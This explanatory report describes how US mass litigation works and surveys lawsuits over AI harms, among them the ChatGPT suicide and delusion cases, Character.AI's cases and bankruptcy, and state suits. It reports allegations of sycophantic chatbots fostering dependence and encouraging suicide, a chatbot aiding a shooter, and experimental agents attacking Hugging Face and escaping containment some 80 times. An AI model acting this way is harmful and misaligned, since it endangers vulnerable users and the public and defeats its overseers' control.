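# Mass litigation over AI harms as a source of evidence and safety standards

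## How courts handle thousands of similar injury claims

Mass litigation is how American courts handle hundreds or thousands of lawsuits alleging that the same product, substance or event injured different people. Past cases have involved asbestos, prescription drugs and contaminated drinking water. Each person normally keeps a separate lawsuit, but one judge oversees the whole group while the lawyers gather evidence. Juries then hear a few of the cases, and most of the rest settle. Multidistrict litigation, the main federal form, accounts for well over half of all federal civil cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rule on Multidistrict Litigation's First Steps Goes Into Effect* (2025). Claims that ChatGPT and other AI products caused deaths, mental illness and violence have begun to enter the system.

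Mass litigation exists to decide who owes money to whom, not to measure how dangerous a product is. But it also brings out internal documents, sworn testimony, expert studies and verdicts, and developers and regulators respond to them. How much they should learn from this material depends on details of procedure, which are easiest to follow through a single invented claim.

### The complaint, and why it is not a class action

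Suppose a woman in Ohio spends several months in long conversations with a chatbot, develops delusions and ends up in a psychiatric hospital for three weeks. Her lawyer, who will take a share of any money she recovers, files a complaint in a federal court in Ohio, alleging that the company designed the chatbot defectively and failed to warn her of the danger. These allegations are still untested. Other users file similar complaints around the country.

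One way to handle many similar claims together is a class action, in which a few named plaintiffs sue for everyone in the same position and the outcome binds every member who has not opted out. Class actions work well when each person has lost a little. Nobody hires a lawyer over a single $30 overcharge, but a class action can combine a million of them into a case worth a lawyer's time.

Injury claims seldom qualify as class actions. Under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a class seeking damages usually has to show that questions common to its members "predominate" over individual ones. In the leading decision, *Amchem Products v. Windsor*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1997) rejected a settlement for a huge class of people exposed to asbestos. The members had been exposed to different products, in different ways and for different lengths of time. Some had no symptoms, while others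 had lung cancer. They also had different smoking histories, and different state laws governed their claims. Their interests conflicted too, since those already ill wanted generous payments immediately, while those still healthy needed a fund that would keep its value for decades.

The Court did not rule out class actions for mass injuries altogether. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, cite a later class settlement, approved by a federal court in 2000, that covered about six million users of diet drugs. But according to *The Short Life and Long Afterlife of the Mass Tort Class Action*, the failure of the Amchem settlement largely ended the use of such class actions for at least two decades. Song (2025), in *Herding Sheep-Shaped Cats (and Other Creatures)*, writes that individual questions of causation still block class actions, so the claims usually go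 to multidistrict litigation and then to a mass settlement. Chatbot claims would raise similar problems, because users talked to different versions of the product for different numbers of hours, and some were ill before they first used it.

### Transfer to one judge

The Ohio claim therefore goes into a multidistrict litigation (MDL), in which one judge handles everything before trial for federal lawsuits from different districts. Congress created the procedure in 1968 through 28 U.S.C. § 1407. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation (the Panel) decides whether to transfer cases. It has seven federal judges from seven different circuits, and four must agree to any action. A party can ask for a transfer, or the Panel can start the process itself. The cases must share at least one question of fact, and the Panel must find that a transfer would be convenient for the parties and witnesses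 and promote the just and efficient conduct of the cases. One shared question is much easier to show than predominance, so claims too varied for a class action can still be handled together before trial.

The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation (2019) says that transferring similar cases to one court is meant to avoid duplicate discovery, prevent inconsistent rulings and conserve the resources of parties, lawyers and courts. The Panel also chooses the judge. Parties cannot appeal its refusal to transfer cases, and they can challenge a transfer only by seeking an extraordinary writ. The transfer covers only pretrial work, and any case still unresolved when that work ends must return to the district it came from.

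The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) has since adopted Rule 16.1, which took effect on December 1, 2025, to guide the opening stage. The MDL judge should hold an early conference, before which the lawyers report their views on who should lead each side's work, how to handle new claims filed directly with the MDL judge, and when the parties will exchange the facts behind their claims and defenses. This exchange matters because a complaint is cheap to file. The Ohio woman might have to produce her hospital records and chat history, and a claimant who never used the product or never had the injury should drop out at this stage.

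Discovery is the stage when each side must hand over documents and data and answer questions under oath. In an MDL, most of it happens once for all the cases. A team of lead lawyers questions the company's engineers and requests its safety tests and internal messages. The Ohio woman's own lawyer can use the results but could hardly have paid for this work alone. The public may see much less, because confidentiality orders often cover the material until someone uses it in court.

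### Expert rulings and the arithmetic of harm

Before a jury hears from a scientific expert, a federal judge has to decide whether the expert's methods are reliable. In injury cases, the argument is usually about two kinds of causation. General causation is whether a product can cause a given kind of injury, and specific causation is whether it caused this person's injury. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) explain to judges in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* that epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, deals with general causation. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025), in the newer edition of the manual that contains that guide, describes the method as evaluating whether a population's exposure is associated with a change in how often a specific disease occurs.

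Suppose that in one year 3 in every 10,000 users of the chatbot enter a hospital with psychosis, compared with 2 in every 10,000 otherwise similar people who do not use it. The lower figure is the background rate, which is how often an injury occurs in comparable people who did not use the product. If researchers can rule out other explanations for the gap, such as that people who are already becoming ill talk to chatbots more, they have shown general causation, meaning that the product can cause the injury. The harm rate is the number of injuries a product causes divided by the number of people exposed to it, over a stated period. Here it is 1 in 10,000 per year, provided that the chatbot does not also prevent some cases.

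Specific causation is harder to prove. The chatbot harmed one of every three users who fell ill, but the rates alone cannot be used to tell which one. A civil plaintiff generally has to show that causation is more likely than not, so on these rates alone the Ohio woman would lose, because the chance that the chatbot caused her illness is one in three. If 5 in 10,000 users fell ill instead, the chatbot would account for three of every five cases, and that chance would be 60%. In practice she would add evidence about her own case, such as her medical history, the timing of her symptoms and what the chatbot wrote to her.

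The same arithmetic shows why the number of lawsuits is poor evidence of how much harm a chatbot causes. At the original rates, 30,000 of a chatbot's 100 million users would be hospitalized with psychosis in a year, and 20,000 of them would have fallen ill anyway. Suppose 1,500 of the 30,000 sue. If the chatbot had harmed no one, lawyers could have found 1,500 plaintiffs just as easily among the 20,000. The 1,500 would also not be a random sample, because lawyers prefer severe injuries and good records, and people sue more readily after seeing news of other suits. This is selection bias, the error that arises when the cases observed differ systematically from the cases of interest.

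If the judge excludes all the plaintiffs' experts on general causation, most or all of the claims in the MDL may fail without a jury hearing any of them.

### Bellwether trials

If the claims survive, the judge and the lawyers pick a few for bellwether trials. Each bellwether trial tries one case from the large group, partly to inform settlement of the rest. The MDL judge's authority under § 1407 covers only pretrial work, so the judge can generally hold the trial in their own district only if the case began there or both sides consent.

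If the first jury awards a man from Texas $8 million, the Ohio woman wins nothing. A verdict for the company wouldn't defeat her claim either, because she was not a party to the trial and is entitled to her own day in court. A Houston case shows how seriously appeals courts take this right. More than 3,000 plaintiffs had sued Chevron over oil waste beneath a residential subdivision, and the trial judge planned to decide the company's liability to all of them through thirty cases, with each side picking fifteen. In *In re Chevron U.S.A.*, Parker (1997), writing for the federal appeals court that covers Texas, allowed the thirty trials but barred the use of their results in the other cases because nobody had shown that the thirty were representative. Parker thought a properly drawn random sample might have been acceptable, but Edith Jones, another judge on the panel, had serious doubts even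 about that.

A defendant has less protection from earlier verdicts than absent plaintiffs do, because it takes part in every trial and can lose the same point repeatedly. After DuPont discharged the chemical C-8 into the Ohio River, three juries found for plaintiffs, and DuPont settled the remaining cases in the MDL. More people then sued, including Travis and Julie Abbott. Relying on the earlier verdicts, the trial court did not let DuPont contest whether it had owed a duty of care, whether it had breached that duty or whether the harm was foreseeable. The Abbotts won roughly $40 million, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the result in *In re E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co* (2022).

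The Supreme Court declined to hear DuPont's appeal. Thomas (2023), dissenting in *E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. Abbott*, objected that the MDL court had described the trials as informational and only later treated them as binding. He also objected that even if DuPont had won all three trials, it could not have used those wins against the Abbotts. The Sixth Circuit covers Ohio, so a chatbot company that kept losing bellwether trials might face the argument that those losses bind it at the Ohio woman's trial.

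### Settlement and payment

After several verdicts, each side has some idea of what juries will do and what more trials would cost, and the lead lawyers negotiate a global settlement, a contract meant to resolve most or all of the grouped claims against a defendant. Most claimants end up bound by this contract. They can usually choose whether to join, although the company may keep the right to withdraw if too few do. The Rhode Center's *Bellwether Trials*, part of a Stanford guide to MDLs, raises the concern that drawing inferences from test cases in this way gives the other claimants little individual consideration.

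If the agreement sets $90,000 for a hospital stay of under a month, the Ohio woman keeps $43,000 after her lawyer takes a third, her health insurer reclaims $12,000 and $5,000 goes to expenses. She qualifies because her records match a category in the payment schedule. The company admits no fault, and no judge or jury has ever decided whether the chatbot caused her illness.

### State courts and attorneys general

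The Panel can move only federal cases. If the woman had sued in a California state court, as many people with claims against California companies do, her case could have joined a Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP), the state's counterpart of an MDL. According to the Judicial Council of California's *Civil Case Coordination*, a party or a presiding judge petitions the state's Chief Justice, who assigns one judge to decide whether to group cases from different counties and, if so, assigns a judge to run them.

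The main difference from an MDL is that a JCCP judge keeps the cases through trial. Under California's *Code of Civil Procedure section 404.1*, one judge hears the grouped actions "for all purposes" and can hold trials anywhere in the state. A JCCP judge can therefore set one trial after another without returning cases to the courts where they were filed or asking for the parties' consent. The judge deciding whether to coordinate the cases must also consider whether they would be likely to settle without coordination.

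A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, sues on behalf of the state, typically under a consumer protection law, for penalties and changes in the company's conduct. The state can often win by proving that the company misled the public, without showing that the product made any particular person ill. Many such suits end in a consent judgment, a settlement entered as an enforceable court order. Section 1407 exempts states' antitrust suits from transfer but not their consumer protection suits, so the Panel can send consumer protection suits filed in federal court to the judge who has the injury claims.

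### Two views of litigation as a source of information

Scholars have long disagreed about whether this litigation yields enough knowledge to justify the effort. The legal scholars Wendy Wagner, Roy Shapira and Alexandra Lahav have defended versions of the claim that it produces safety information that markets and regulators miss. The argument is that a company sees the complaints, the failed tests and its employees' worried emails, while customers and regulators see mostly what it chooses or has to disclose. An injured person's lawyer has a financial reason to look for the rest and the legal power to get it through discovery. Anyone can use what comes out in open court, including people who will never sue.

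Polinsky and Shavell make the fullest case for the opposing claim, that liability is a costly and distorted signal. They grant that it can make products safer, bring prices into line with risks and compensate victims. But they count only what liability adds when sales already fall after a product hurts people, regulators already set standards and insurers already pay many medical bills. In the existing studies, which covered several widely sold products, they found no measurable gain in safety for any of them. On average, the two sides spend more than a dollar on legal expenses for every dollar that reaches a victim. Companies pass those expenses on to buyers, so a product's price can overstate its danger and deter people who would have been better off buying it. Polinsky and Shavell's conclusion is meant to hold even if courts apply the law without bias and measure damages correctly.

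*Does Product Liability Make Us Safer*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that if courts are harder on novel risks than on familiar ones, companies may hold back new products that are safer overall.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, called Polinsky and Shavell's evidence "surprisingly scant". They wrote that it consisted of anecdotes about falling sales, some inconclusive studies and a little economic theory, and they doubted that any body of law could pass such a test. They also thought Polinsky and Shavell trusted markets and regulators far too much. Goldberg and Zipursky's own case for liability rests largely on accountability, the principle that people wrongfully injured by a dangerous product should be able to hold its maker to account, so it does not need litigation to produce information. They concede that judges and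 jurors sometimes mishandle scientific information, which makes it harder to treat verdicts as findings about safety.

Much of the dispute is about whether customers and regulators would learn of a danger without lawsuits. Polinsky and Shavell think they usually would for drugs and cars, whose failures attract attention, and consider liability more useful for products that are not widely sold. Chatbots are very widely used, but their alleged injuries develop in private conversations and their regulation is much newer than that of drugs or cars, so the argument applies to them only partly. It is weaker still when a chatbot's user attacks someone, because the victim was never the company's customer and cannot punish it by going elsewhere. Polinsky and Shavell accept that the case for liability is stronger for such injuries to strangers.

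## The lawsuits over AI behaviour filed so far

Most of the public record on AI injuries consists of plaintiffs' allegations and companies' responses. The main group of claims is *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP 5431) in San Francisco. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) combined twelve lawsuits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for coordinated handling. Other families have sued Character.AI, a smaller chatbot company, in federal courts. At least ten states have also sued OpenAI, mostly over its public statements about safety.

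### How the ChatGPT cases came together

Matthew and Maria Raine brought the first of the ChatGPT cases on August 26, 2025, alleging that the chatbot caused the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. On November 6, two organizations that specialize in suing technology companies, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law, filed seven more cases in Los Angeles and San Francisco. On November 14, they asked the state to group all eight cases, including the Raines', which a different firm was handling.

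Five of the eight cases in the petition concern the suicides of people aged 16 to 48. In the other three, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT gave them delusions. The plaintiffs in all eight cases blame the same version, GPT-4o, for harm that arose in or after April 2025. They object to features such as a memory that kept intimate details from earlier conversations, a manner that imitated human empathy, and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and affirm whatever they feel. They allege that OpenAI designed these features to make people dependent on the product and released it without reasonable testing or warnings.

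The lawyers argued for grouping the cases mostly on practical grounds. They expected to question at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and to go through terabytes of data. Discovery had not begun in any of the cases, so grouping them would mean repeating little work. The lawyers also asserted that chatbots like ChatGPT can cause psychosis, and cited psychiatric papers. Whether they can is the question of general causation, which a judge doesn't have to answer to group cases.

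OpenAI filed a brief supporting the petition. The plaintiffs who objected were the Raines and First County Bank, which is suing for the estate of a Connecticut woman whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) attributes the objections to a single plaintiffs' lawyer. Judge Stephen Murphy heard arguments on January 30, 2026, and granted the petition. The newspaper counted thirteen cases rather than twelve, probably because it included one that Murphy left out for lack of proper notice.

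One possible reason to object is in Murphy's written order of February 3, which froze all twelve cases until a new judge took over. Until then, nobody could file discovery motions or continue litigating whether the complaints were legally sound. Murphy also took OpenAI's own motion for a stay off the calendar because it was no longer needed. The Raines had sued ten weeks before any of the other plaintiffs and had little to gain from waiting for them.

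The cases then went to Judge Ethan Schulman. At a hearing on July 24, plaintiffs' lawyers said about two dozen suits were pending and the number could soon reach 50 or more, as Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Microsoft was also a defendant by then. In early August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), Schulman appointed four co-lead counsel, a liaison counsel and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs. He warned that he would change the team if its members could not work together. The coordinated group was smaller than the total number of suits, with 19 cases according to the Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*.

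OpenAI claimed 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in August 2025. Even 50 lawsuits would be very few by comparison, but the rate of harm can't be calculated from the number of lawsuits.

The August order organized the plaintiffs' lawyers but decided nothing about ChatGPT. In their petition, the lawyers had predicted that OpenAI would first file a demurrer, a motion arguing that a complaint fails even if everything in it is true. They expected each side to challenge the other's experts later.

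Four more plaintiffs sued in San Francisco on October 14, 2026, and their lawyers expect the cases to join the existing group (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). One suit concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiff in that suit, alleges that he had no history of mental illness and that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering. Two other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of conversation with ChatGPT drove them into psychosis.

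### Character.AI's cases and its bankruptcy

The first American wrongful-death suit of this kind was against Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after her son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14. She alleged that a humanlike chatbot drew him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, as Jones (2026) recounts in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*.

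In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss much of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that she treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's allegations focused on specific design features. Conway was also not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. Two months later she denied a request for an early appeal of the ruling.

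At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway made no finding on whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death. Her ruling does not bind other courts, though plaintiffs suing OpenAI can cite it.

By November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law had six cases against Character.AI in federal courts. In January 2026 the company agreed to settle five, including Garcia's, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case in October, and no jury heard the evidence about Sewell's death.

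On October 12, 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which allows a company to reorganize or sell itself under a court's supervision. The company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement," in a filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The costs seem to have been the bigger problem, since Character.AI spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month.

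Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company and turns people with unsettled claims into creditors. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI proposed to sell its assets free and clear of all claims. If the court agrees, the buyer can run the platform without inheriting the lawsuits, and injured users will have to seek payment from whatever money is left for creditors. They might also pursue Google, which is not bankrupt.

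The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform, with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney bid $20 million, mainly for a license to some of the technology. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8.

A coalition of state attorneys general has objected to the sale and wants the court to exclude certain sensitive user data and any models the company trained on it. Kentucky has separately sued Character.AI. According to Jones, the state alleges that the company failed to get parents' consent for children under 13 and used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model.

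### The Florida shooting and the states' cases against OpenAI

OpenAI faces three suits in a Florida federal court over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The family of a man who died in the attack filed one of them on May 10, 2026, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the shooting (Brown, 2026, *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*). By October OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss all three suits.

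Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, the first state to do so, and named the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Eight more states followed on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They share lawyers, and their complaints have long passages in common, but each state sued separately in its own courts. According to Bernard and Hendrix, they mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims, especially to parents, that its products were safe. Their examples of harm range from suicide and violence to dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

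Including Florida's, these cases raise many of the same claims in courts in nine states. The Panel cannot bring the cases together while they remain in those courts, so OpenAI could win in Idaho and lose in Iowa on nearly identical complaints.

California's suit is about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has made admissions about the incident, so the dispute is mainly about whether it broke the law. On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco for unfair competition and public nuisance, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). A public nuisance is conduct that interferes with a right everyone shares, such as public safety, so the state doesn't need an injured customer. Bonta wants civil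 penalties and a court order changing how OpenAI operates.

Bonta said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 known incidents involving "loss of control." Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, reports the allegation as more than 80 escapes from containment. The number is hard to interpret without a description of each incident, because it could include both an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and one that broke into another company's servers. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

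The eight October complaints cited the Hugging Face attack, and Iowa's included a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. News reports nonetheless described California's later suit as apparently the first by a state over the attack.

### Which claims share enough facts

California's test for grouping cases is easy to meet. The lawyers in the ChatGPT petition relied on *McGhan Medical Corp. v. Superior Court*, a 1992 decision about 600 breast implant cases. The trial judge had refused to coordinate them because they involved different makers, designs, warnings and injuries. The appeals court disagreed because the lawyers could still prepare the cases better together. The federal test is also easy to meet. In practice, grouping depends on how much of the evidence overlaps.

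The evidence overlaps most between suicide and delusion claims. Many of these claims concern the same model over the same months, and the plaintiffs want the same documents on how OpenAI designed and tested it. Some plaintiffs allege both injuries. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Where the user lived matters little, since a Canadian mother has sued in California over her daughter's death, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. Specific causation will still vary a great deal between cases. A jury may see a 15-year-old with no psychiatric history very differently from an adult who was already ill.

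Claims about violence are harder to group. The Soelberg case is already in the San Francisco group, and it makes sense there if the plaintiffs argue that the chatbot fed a delusion that led to the killing. The Florida State suits are about help with planning an attack. They overlap almost entirely with one another, because they concern the same gunman and shooting, but much less with the suicide cases.

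Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a man blames ChatGPT's inaccurate advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, for his delay in seeking care. He then suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. His claim might share evidence about warnings with the other lawsuits, but OpenAI's tests of how ChatGPT responds to suicidal users would not help him much, and he would need different medical experts.

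Claims against Character.AI could draw on the same psychiatric research as the ChatGPT cases, but discovery about one company's product would be of little use against the other's. The agent cases have the least in common with the rest, because their evidence is about how OpenAI contained and monitored its agents during testing, and nobody in them claims that a conversation made them ill. The same question of which cases to group together arises in federal court, where the Panel received a request in October 2026 to create an MDL.

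### Legal questions that could end the cases early

Strict product liability makes a company pay for injuries from a defective product even if the company was careful. It applies only to products. In its San Francisco filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service," the National Law Review notes. In Florida, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Plaintiffs answer, as Garcia did, that they are suing over particular features the company designed.

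Judges have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. In 2023 a California state judge dismissed a negligent design claim against Meta because Facebook was "more akin to a service than a product." That same year, a federal judge in California instead considered the platforms' features one at a time. If OpenAI successfully argues that ChatGPT is not a product, plaintiffs can still claim negligence, which requires them to prove that the company was careless. But the claim dismissed against Meta was itself a negligence claim, so negligence claims against OpenAI may also fail.

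Plaintiffs who get past this point often have to show that a safer design was feasible. According to the National Law Review, this is likely to be difficult because no one programs a chatbot's individual replies. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, saying that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses certain words over others. This seems less of an obstacle in complaints about long-term memory or the lack of a rule for ending dangerous conversations, because a company can remove the memory or add the rule without knowing why the model produced a given sentence.

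Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from civil claims over content that other people provide. Social media companies have used it successfully against claims about their users' posts. An AI company could argue that its chatbot merely reworks other people's writing in response to users' prompts. Plaintiffs can reply that the company's own model composed the words, and that they are suing over design rather than publication. The plaintiffs' argument appears stronger, because Section 230 does not protect a company from claims over content it helped create.

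The First Amendment defense is less settled. Character.AI argued that its users have a right to receive what the chatbot writes. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she left open whether the output was protected speech. In one of the Florida State cases, a widow has told the court that OpenAI cannot use free speech as a defense (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

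Whether a claim is treated as one about design or content may depend on what the plaintiff thinks the company should have done. OpenAI says the gunman misused factual information, and a rule against giving people facts comes close to a restriction on content. A claim that ChatGPT should have detected a crisis and stopped the conversation is easier to present as a complaint about design.

Causation is another difficulty in the suicide and violence cases, because a person chose to act after the conversation and that act caused the injury. Courts have traditionally treated a suicide or a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation, with exceptions, particularly when the defendant should have foreseen the act or caused the mental state that led to it. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the Florida State gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented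 the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The plaintiffs in the San Francisco cases allege that ChatGPT often failed to recognize signs of acute distress or respond properly to them. If a user's messages show those signs, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that a suicide was unforeseeable. A gunman who asks only factual questions may reveal much less about what he intends.

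Four of the original suicide suits also rely on a California law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage suicide. Breaking a safety law can count as evidence of negligence, and sometimes establishes it. But the requirement that the act be deliberate is a problem for the plaintiffs, because a language model wrote the messages and OpenAI may not have known about them. The plaintiffs would probably have to tie the encouragement to choices that people at the company made.

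Plaintiffs who allege only delusions can avoid much of this argument, because they say the conversations themselves made them ill. They still have to prove that a chatbot can cause psychosis at all.

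## What court statistics show about grouping and settlement

Federal suits over AI will form a multidistrict litigation (MDL) only if the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation agrees to send them to one judge, and its past decisions give a rough idea of the odds. In the year ending September 30, 2025, lawyers filed 39 motions to centralize cases and the Panel granted 19, according to its *Statistical Analysis of Multidistrict Litigation Under 28 U.S.C. § 1407*. The 19 were not all among the 39, so the success rate isn't simply 19 out of 39. Some of the year's rulings were on motions from the year before, and some of the 39 were still pending when the year ended. A few motions never got a ruling because lawyers withdrew them or they became moot.

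Counting only rulings gives a more accurate grant rate. The Panel reported 14 denials that year, so it granted 19 of 33 motions, or 58%. (Its case-by-case list shows 13 denials, which would make the rate 59%.) The Panel's *Calendar Year Statistics* (2026) lists 21 grants and 15 denials for calendar 2025, again 58%. Dechert, a law firm that defends companies, wrote that the Panel granted 21 of the 32 petitions it considered in 2025. But 32 is the number filed that year, so the resulting rate of 66% is too high.

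The grant rate also changes over time. The Panel granted 28 motions and denied 33 in 2018, then granted 20 and denied 9 in 2023. Lawyers filed 74 motions in 2016 and only 32 in 2025, so they may have become more selective. *Multidistrict Centralization* (Lee, Borden and colleagues, 2015), which covers an earlier period, found that the Panel had become more likely to grant motions, though not in the last years studied. Other things equal, the Panel was also more likely to centralize cases that included class action allegations.

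Even a correct rate covers only the groups of cases whose lawyers thought a motion worth filing. Karen Caldwell, the Panel's chair, told Ruiz (2024) that centralization is "a last resort" for parties who have already considered alternatives such as voluntary coordination. Cases can also be grouped after a first request fails. Lawyers withdrew a motion to group antitrust suits against GoodRx, a drug discount company, and a second motion succeeded within the same fiscal year.

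### One company or a whole industry

On December 10, 2025, the Panel refused to group 39 suits alleging that Roblox, Fortnite and Minecraft had addicted children to video games. It had already rejected a version with more than 30 defendants in its *Order Denying Transfer* (2024), so the lawyers had narrowed the second request to those three games. In the *Order Denying Transfer* (2025), the Panel doubted that the case would stay narrow, because the children had probably played other games, which might be relevant to what caused the addiction even if nobody sued their makers. The Panel also thought the lawyers could coordinate informally, because 29 of the 39 cases were in two courts.

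Two days later, in its *Transfer Order* (2025), the Panel grouped nearly 80 cases alleging that predators had used Roblox to find and groom children. Many of these cases also named Discord, Snap or Meta, so cases with several defendants can still be grouped. But every case involved Roblox, and the plaintiffs said the platforms had together caused a single injury. The cases were spread over 18 districts, which made informal coordination harder. The defendants were also likely to share defenses, including Section 230, the First Amendment and the argument that a third party's crime had caused the harm.

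The Panel separated companies even more clearly in its *Transfer Order* (2026) on spinal cord stimulators, implants that treat chronic pain. It refused patients' request for one MDL covering several competing manufacturers because the companies had not acted together and each had its own devices and regulatory history, so discovery about one would reveal little about another. A joint MDL would also require protecting each company's trade secrets from its rivals and might require more bellwether trials. The Panel instead created an MDL for Boston Scientific alone, which faced 23 cases in nine districts.

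The Panel could not do the same for Abbott, another manufacturer, because all four Abbott cases in the motion were in one Illinois district and the statute requires cases in at least two districts. According to Mealey's *JPMDL To Consider Abbott-Only MDL For Spinal Cord Stimulator Injury Cases* (2026), the Panel scheduled arguments on a new Abbott-only request for September 24.

Differences between injuries seem to matter less than differences between companies. The Boston Scientific patients reported burns, shocks, nerve damage and poor pain relief, and the Panel said that plaintiffs need not have identical injuries. But the Panel can also split one product's claims by injury. Dechert notes that the Panel created a second MDL for people who say that GLP-1 drugs, used for diabetes and weight loss, damaged their vision. The first MDL covers stomach and bowel injuries, and the same judge oversees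 both.

None of these orders is evidence that a product is dangerous. Boston Scientific predicted that federal regulation of medical devices would defeat the patients' claims, and the Panel replied that it had no authority to judge whether that was right. Caldwell told Ruiz that the Panel never considers how strong a case is.

### A few huge dockets

The 21 motions that the Panel granted in 2025 covered 278 cases, an average of 13 each. Some of those groups will grow much larger. The Panel's *MDL Statistics Report* (2026) lists 162 MDLs with a total of 205,540 cases pending on August 3, 2026. The 21 largest MDLs had 94% of the cases, and one of them, over Johnson & Johnson's talcum powder, had 68,914, a third of the total. The 112 MDLs with 100 or fewer pending cases had about 1% combined.

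MDLs grow mostly after the Panel has acted. Of the 37,735 cases that joined MDLs in fiscal 2025, lawyers filed 36,337 directly in the receiving district, and the Panel transferred only 1,398 from elsewhere. Direct filing lets a lawyer in Ohio add a client to an MDL in New Jersey without first suing in Ohio and waiting for a transfer. It also makes the number of cases at the time of a motion a poor guide to the eventual total.

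The extreme example is the litigation over 3M's military earplugs, which veterans blamed for hearing loss. It reached 391,225 cases, about 30% of all cases ever included in an MDL, and now has two left. It was large enough to distort national statistics. According to a federal courts report quoted in CPR's *MDL Cases Soar*, new earplug suits fell from 23,624 in fiscal 2024 to 15 in fiscal 2025. New federal civil cases rose by 4% overall that year, but by 14% when earplug suits are excluded.

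### How few cases go home

In fiscal 2025 the Panel sent only 57 unresolved cases back to their original districts for trial, while 163,817 ended in the receiving courts. About 90% of those ended in the Florida district that handled the earplug suits, which 3M had agreed to settle in 2023. But returns were rare elsewhere too. Even if all 57 came from other districts, only about one in 300 cases that left MDLs there was sent back. Since 1968, the share sent back is 1.6%. Williams and George (2013), in *Who Will Manage Complex Civil Litigation?*, concluded that the Panel in practice controls where these disputes are litigated.

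The other cases may not all have settled, because a case also ends in the receiving court if the judge dismisses it, rules for the company before trial or throws it out because the plaintiff stopped responding. Insurance Business' *MDL wave poised to reshape 2026 casualty landscape* cites data from Verisk, an insurance data company, showing that 48 MDLs closed over two years and 22 of them ended in settlement. That count gives a tiny MDL the same weight as one with thousands of plaintiffs, so it doesn't show what share of injured people received money.

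### Claims without proof of use or injury

Some plaintiffs in large MDLs never used the product or never had the injury. In the late 2010s, a subcommittee of the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Civil Rules reported that it most often heard that 20 to 30% of claims were unsupportable, a category that included claims filed too late. It also heard estimates as high as 40 or 50% for certain litigations. These figures were the impressions of experienced lawyers and judges, and nobody had audited a representative sample of claims.

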